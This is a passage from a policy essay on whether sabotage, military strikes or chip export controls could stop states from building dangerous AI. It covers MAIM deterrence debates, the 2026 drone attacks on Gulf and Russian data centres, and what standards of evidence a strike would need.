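| Concentration | Often one or two main sites | One site or several linked ones | One building |
| Time to rebuild | Years | Months or years, depending on the supply of chips | Weeks with spare chips, much longer under an embargo |
| Copying | Bomb material can be moved but not duplicated | Weights can be copied | Weights can be copied |
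| Renting capacity abroad | Hardly possible | Common | Common |
| Civilian use | Electricity, research, medicine | Banking, payments, business software | Research or local services |

Copying and renting are the biggest differences. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained a model called Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, and then let anyone download it. The model has 180 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and it learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token:

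6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A small state has already trained a model using almost four times the computation that the MIRI treaty draft would allow, without any known disaster. An attacker would have found little to bomb in Abu Dhabi, because the chips belonged to Amazon. Nobody could have destroyed the weights once they were public, since at two bytes per number they take up 360 gigabytes and anyone could keep a copy on a portable drive.

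Destroying a state's chips would still hinder its AI project, because the state needs them to train its next model or to run many copies of its current one. A government left with only the weights would have to find computing power elsewhere, but it would not have to start over the way Syria would have had to after losing its reactor.

A large data centre campus is easy to hit. "Data centers are soft targets," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Knowing what the chips inside are doing is much harder. The same building can train a dangerous model or run a chatbot, and satellite images don't show which. IAEA inspectors can find uranium particles years after someone handled the material, but a finished training run leaves no such trace outside the data centre.

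### Who owns the clusters?

Most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States and China and belong to companies from those countries. Smaller states that host big clusters tend to partner with American firms. Russia is a partial exception because its own companies run its AI data centres, though they use American chips.

| Host | Site | Who is behind it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
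| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus | G42, an Emirati company, is building it; OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| United Arab Emirates | 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi | Microsoft | Under construction |
| Saudi Arabia | The kingdom's first AI zone | Amazon, for up to 50 megawatts | Planned for 2028 |
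| Russia | Sasovo | Yandex, a Russian technology company | Hit by Ukrainian drones |
| Russia | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Hit by Ukrainian drones |

Stargate UAE's first phase will cost about $30 billion. The project's other partners include Nvidia and Cisco, both American, and Japan's SoftBank. OpenAI had not yet signed a lease, according to people quoted in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a September *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

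If Washington feared what the Emirates were doing with that campus, it could order American companies to stop supplying and operating it. If Beijing attacked the campus out of the same fear, it would destroy property in which some of America's largest companies had a stake. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, so an American strike there could hit a Chinese company's work. The governments of a data centre's foreign customers might therefore retaliate, even if the small state hosting it could not.

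The clusters that are easiest for a foreign attacker to find often have powerful foreign partners, which makes them awkward to strike. A state that wanted a project beyond outside control would be more likely to build a smaller one, with its own chips, at an undisclosed site.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Another Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April.

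More than six months after the strikes, Amazon had restored only five services at its Abu Dhabi facility and five in Bahrain, according to the *Journal* report. More than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and more than 140 in Bahrain. In September the company said it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers had lost their data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

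These sites handled banking, payments, food delivery and business software. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military also ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected it. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, argued that a data centre serving both the economy and military purposes loses its immunity as a civilian site. That goes too far, because even when military use makes a building a lawful target, an attacker must still weigh the harm to everyone else who depends on it.

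Iran was fighting a war rather than enforcing a rule against dangerous AI. But in October the speaker of its parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and firms in the region that gave money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions". Others have often treated Iran as an outlaw, and now it was claiming the right to decide which AI projects its neighbours could host.

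Ukraine came closer to hitting an AI project as such. That month its drones struck five Russian data centres, three of them Yandex's, as Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported. The Sasovo data centre housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to train its language model. But President Volodymyr Zelensky called the campaign a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). An industrial plant stands beside the Sasovo data centre and may have been the intended target there.

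Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. Yandex declined to say what had happened to the supercomputers. The Czech report *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* (volny.centrum.cz) noted that a claim that all three were out of action had not been independently confirmed.

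The Gulf attacks show that drones can close a data centre for months. By late October, the Russian sites had been damaged for only a few weeks, though experts cited by Euronews thought restoring them could take months or years. Neither campaign yet shows how long an attack can delay a model's training, which an attacker enforcing a ban would need to know.

### Would threats of sabotage deter anyone?

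A threat that deterred a state from starting a dangerous project would be better than an attack. Under MAIM, great powers would rely on such threats against each other. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also worked on the institute's treaty draft, lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds that MAIM struggles to meet them.

One problem is where to draw the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Dan Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this may be too late, because such systems might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, and developers keep improving a model after its main training. A state could also advance in steps so small that no single one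 seemed to justify an attack.

Monitoring adds to the difficulty. MAIM's supporters would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it needs those inspections to detect.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The comparison with the grid is limited because a blackout is obvious, while a foreign government may not notice that a rival's research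 has sped up.

The critics also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer could rebuild or move its training to another site. Abecassis reports that in war games, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats can be useful without stopping a project, because a developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on defence and may choose less dangerous methods. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later the United States attacked Iran again, and inspectors have still not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium, so the comparison now supports the critics.

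Force could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue. Abecassis adds that if sabotage only delays a project, a state would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation more likely.

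Hendrycks and Khoja think a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that escalating gradually through limited attacks would at least give both sides time to stop. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They are treating a future advantage as if it were an attack, as Israel did when it bombed Osirak.

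Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on the argument. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent that the United States would back down:

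0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 0.25

These are one analyst's judgements. He treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a sequence of steps can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

Barnett and Scher also noted that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough to let rival governments watch the work and sabotage it. That level of security would be hard to maintain for long.

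### When the target cannot hit back

Of the objections to using force, the risk of escalation weakens most when the target is a small state. A small state cannot answer an American or Chinese attack with nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack it is easier to believe. But it may have allies, and it may be able to harm third parties. Iran, for example, could not stop the American bombing but could shut down Amazon's data centres in neighbouring countries.

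The objection about delay is also weaker, at least for a state under an embargo. A country that had smuggled in the only 1,000 chips it had would take longer to replace them than the United States would. But it could still rent computing power abroad or continue from a copy of its model's weights.

Red lines are no easier to monitor in a small state. A great power may have better spies than its target, but a smaller project is easier to hide.

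Attacking a smaller state's AI project also might not make anyone safer. A project two years behind the leading American and Chinese companies is unlikely to produce superintelligence before they do unless it steals one of their models, so destroying it while they continue would barely reduce the danger to humanity. The case for force is much stronger if the leaders have already stopped and the smaller state is using the pause to overtake them. A government that wants to bomb such a project to protect humanity should therefore halt its own project first.

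### What proof would be enough?

An attacker would need good evidence that the project existed, that it was likely to produce something catastrophic, that a strike would prevent this, and that nothing milder would work in time. Spies might be able to confirm that the project exists, but showing that it is likely to produce something catastrophic is much harder, because developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

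The IAEA can check some of an accuser's claims about a nuclear programme, but nobody has comparable powers over AI. METR and similar research groups depend on developers for access, which a secret project would not give them. So the attacker's own intelligence agencies would provide the evidence, and its political leaders would decide whether it was good enough, as happened when the United States judged Iraq's weapons in 2003.

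Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects above a treaty's limit are dangerous, and that intelligence agencies identify nine of those ten but wrongly accuse one in twenty of the rest. They would accuse about 58 projects, only nine of them dangerous. If every accused project were attacked, about five in six strikes would hit a harmless one.

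Someone who fears extinction might accept that ratio. If a project has even a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, far more than a raid on one building would normally kill. That is a serious reason to treat extinction differently from an ordinary military threat, as is the fact that no one would survive to learn from the mistake of waiting.

But the same calculation would justify bombing almost any advanced AI project, including those of the leading American companies. It also leaves out the harm the strike might do, such as starting a war or leading other governments to hide their projects and rush them with less attention to safety. The case for a strike depends on how much it would reduce the total risk, and a very large estimate of the danger is not enough to establish that.

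### The case for a last-resort strike

Suppose the United States and China have stopped training more powerful AI systems, and let each other's inspectors confirm it. A smaller state is training a system much more powerful than any before it. Defectors and outside scientists agree that its developers cannot control the system. The government has refused inspections and an offer of shared computing power, and the training will finish in a week. The data centre is remote, so an attack would probably kill few people. Delaney mentions siting data centres away from cities for this reason.

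In that case the government would be imposing a risk of death on billions of people who had never agreed to it. Its sovereignty would give it a claim to run its own affairs, but hardly to risk everyone else's lives. If a strike could stop the system, it would be hard to explain to other countries why they had to wait. This argument would apply to a democracy or an ally as much as to a rogue state.

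But an attacker is unlikely to have strong evidence that an AI project is dangerous while a strike could still stop it. Israel could tell that Al Kibar was a reactor before Syria had loaded any fuel. With AI, the best proof that a model is dangerous comes from watching what it can do, and by then someone may have copied its weights, so the model could survive a strike. An attacker that strikes early enough to prevent copying will usually be unable to show that the project was dangerous.

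Under present conditions, this objection is stronger than the case for force. The leading powers have not stopped their own AI projects, no inspectorate exists, and no government can show that a strike would remove the danger. If those things changed, an absolute ban on force would be hard to defend. Until then, a rule permitting last-resort strikes would mainly give powerful states another reason to attack weaker ones.

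### Withholding or sharing chips

Export controls work more slowly than bombs, but they can limit a project before it becomes dangerous. Yandex's most powerful supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021. By October 2026 it had fallen to between 101st and 200th because sanctions prevented the company from upgrading it, according to volny.centrum.cz. That decline came before Ukraine attacked, and it killed nobody. Companies can evade the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in another country. The controls also hold back hospitals and universities that have no interest in superintelligence.

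Sharing access gives a government less reason to evade the controls. EnterpriseAM reported that in July 2026 the United States let G42 and American companies in the Emirates obtain advanced chips without export licences. American companies are deeply involved in the resulting projects, so Washington is more likely to learn what happens there than in a hidden cluster. Winter-Levy has criticised this approach for making the United States depend on other countries for computing power it may need itself.

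An arrangement like this benefits both sides, but it is unequal because a state that relies on American companies for computing power can lose it without a military strike. The US government may find that reassuring, while other governments may see it as a reason to acquire their own chips.
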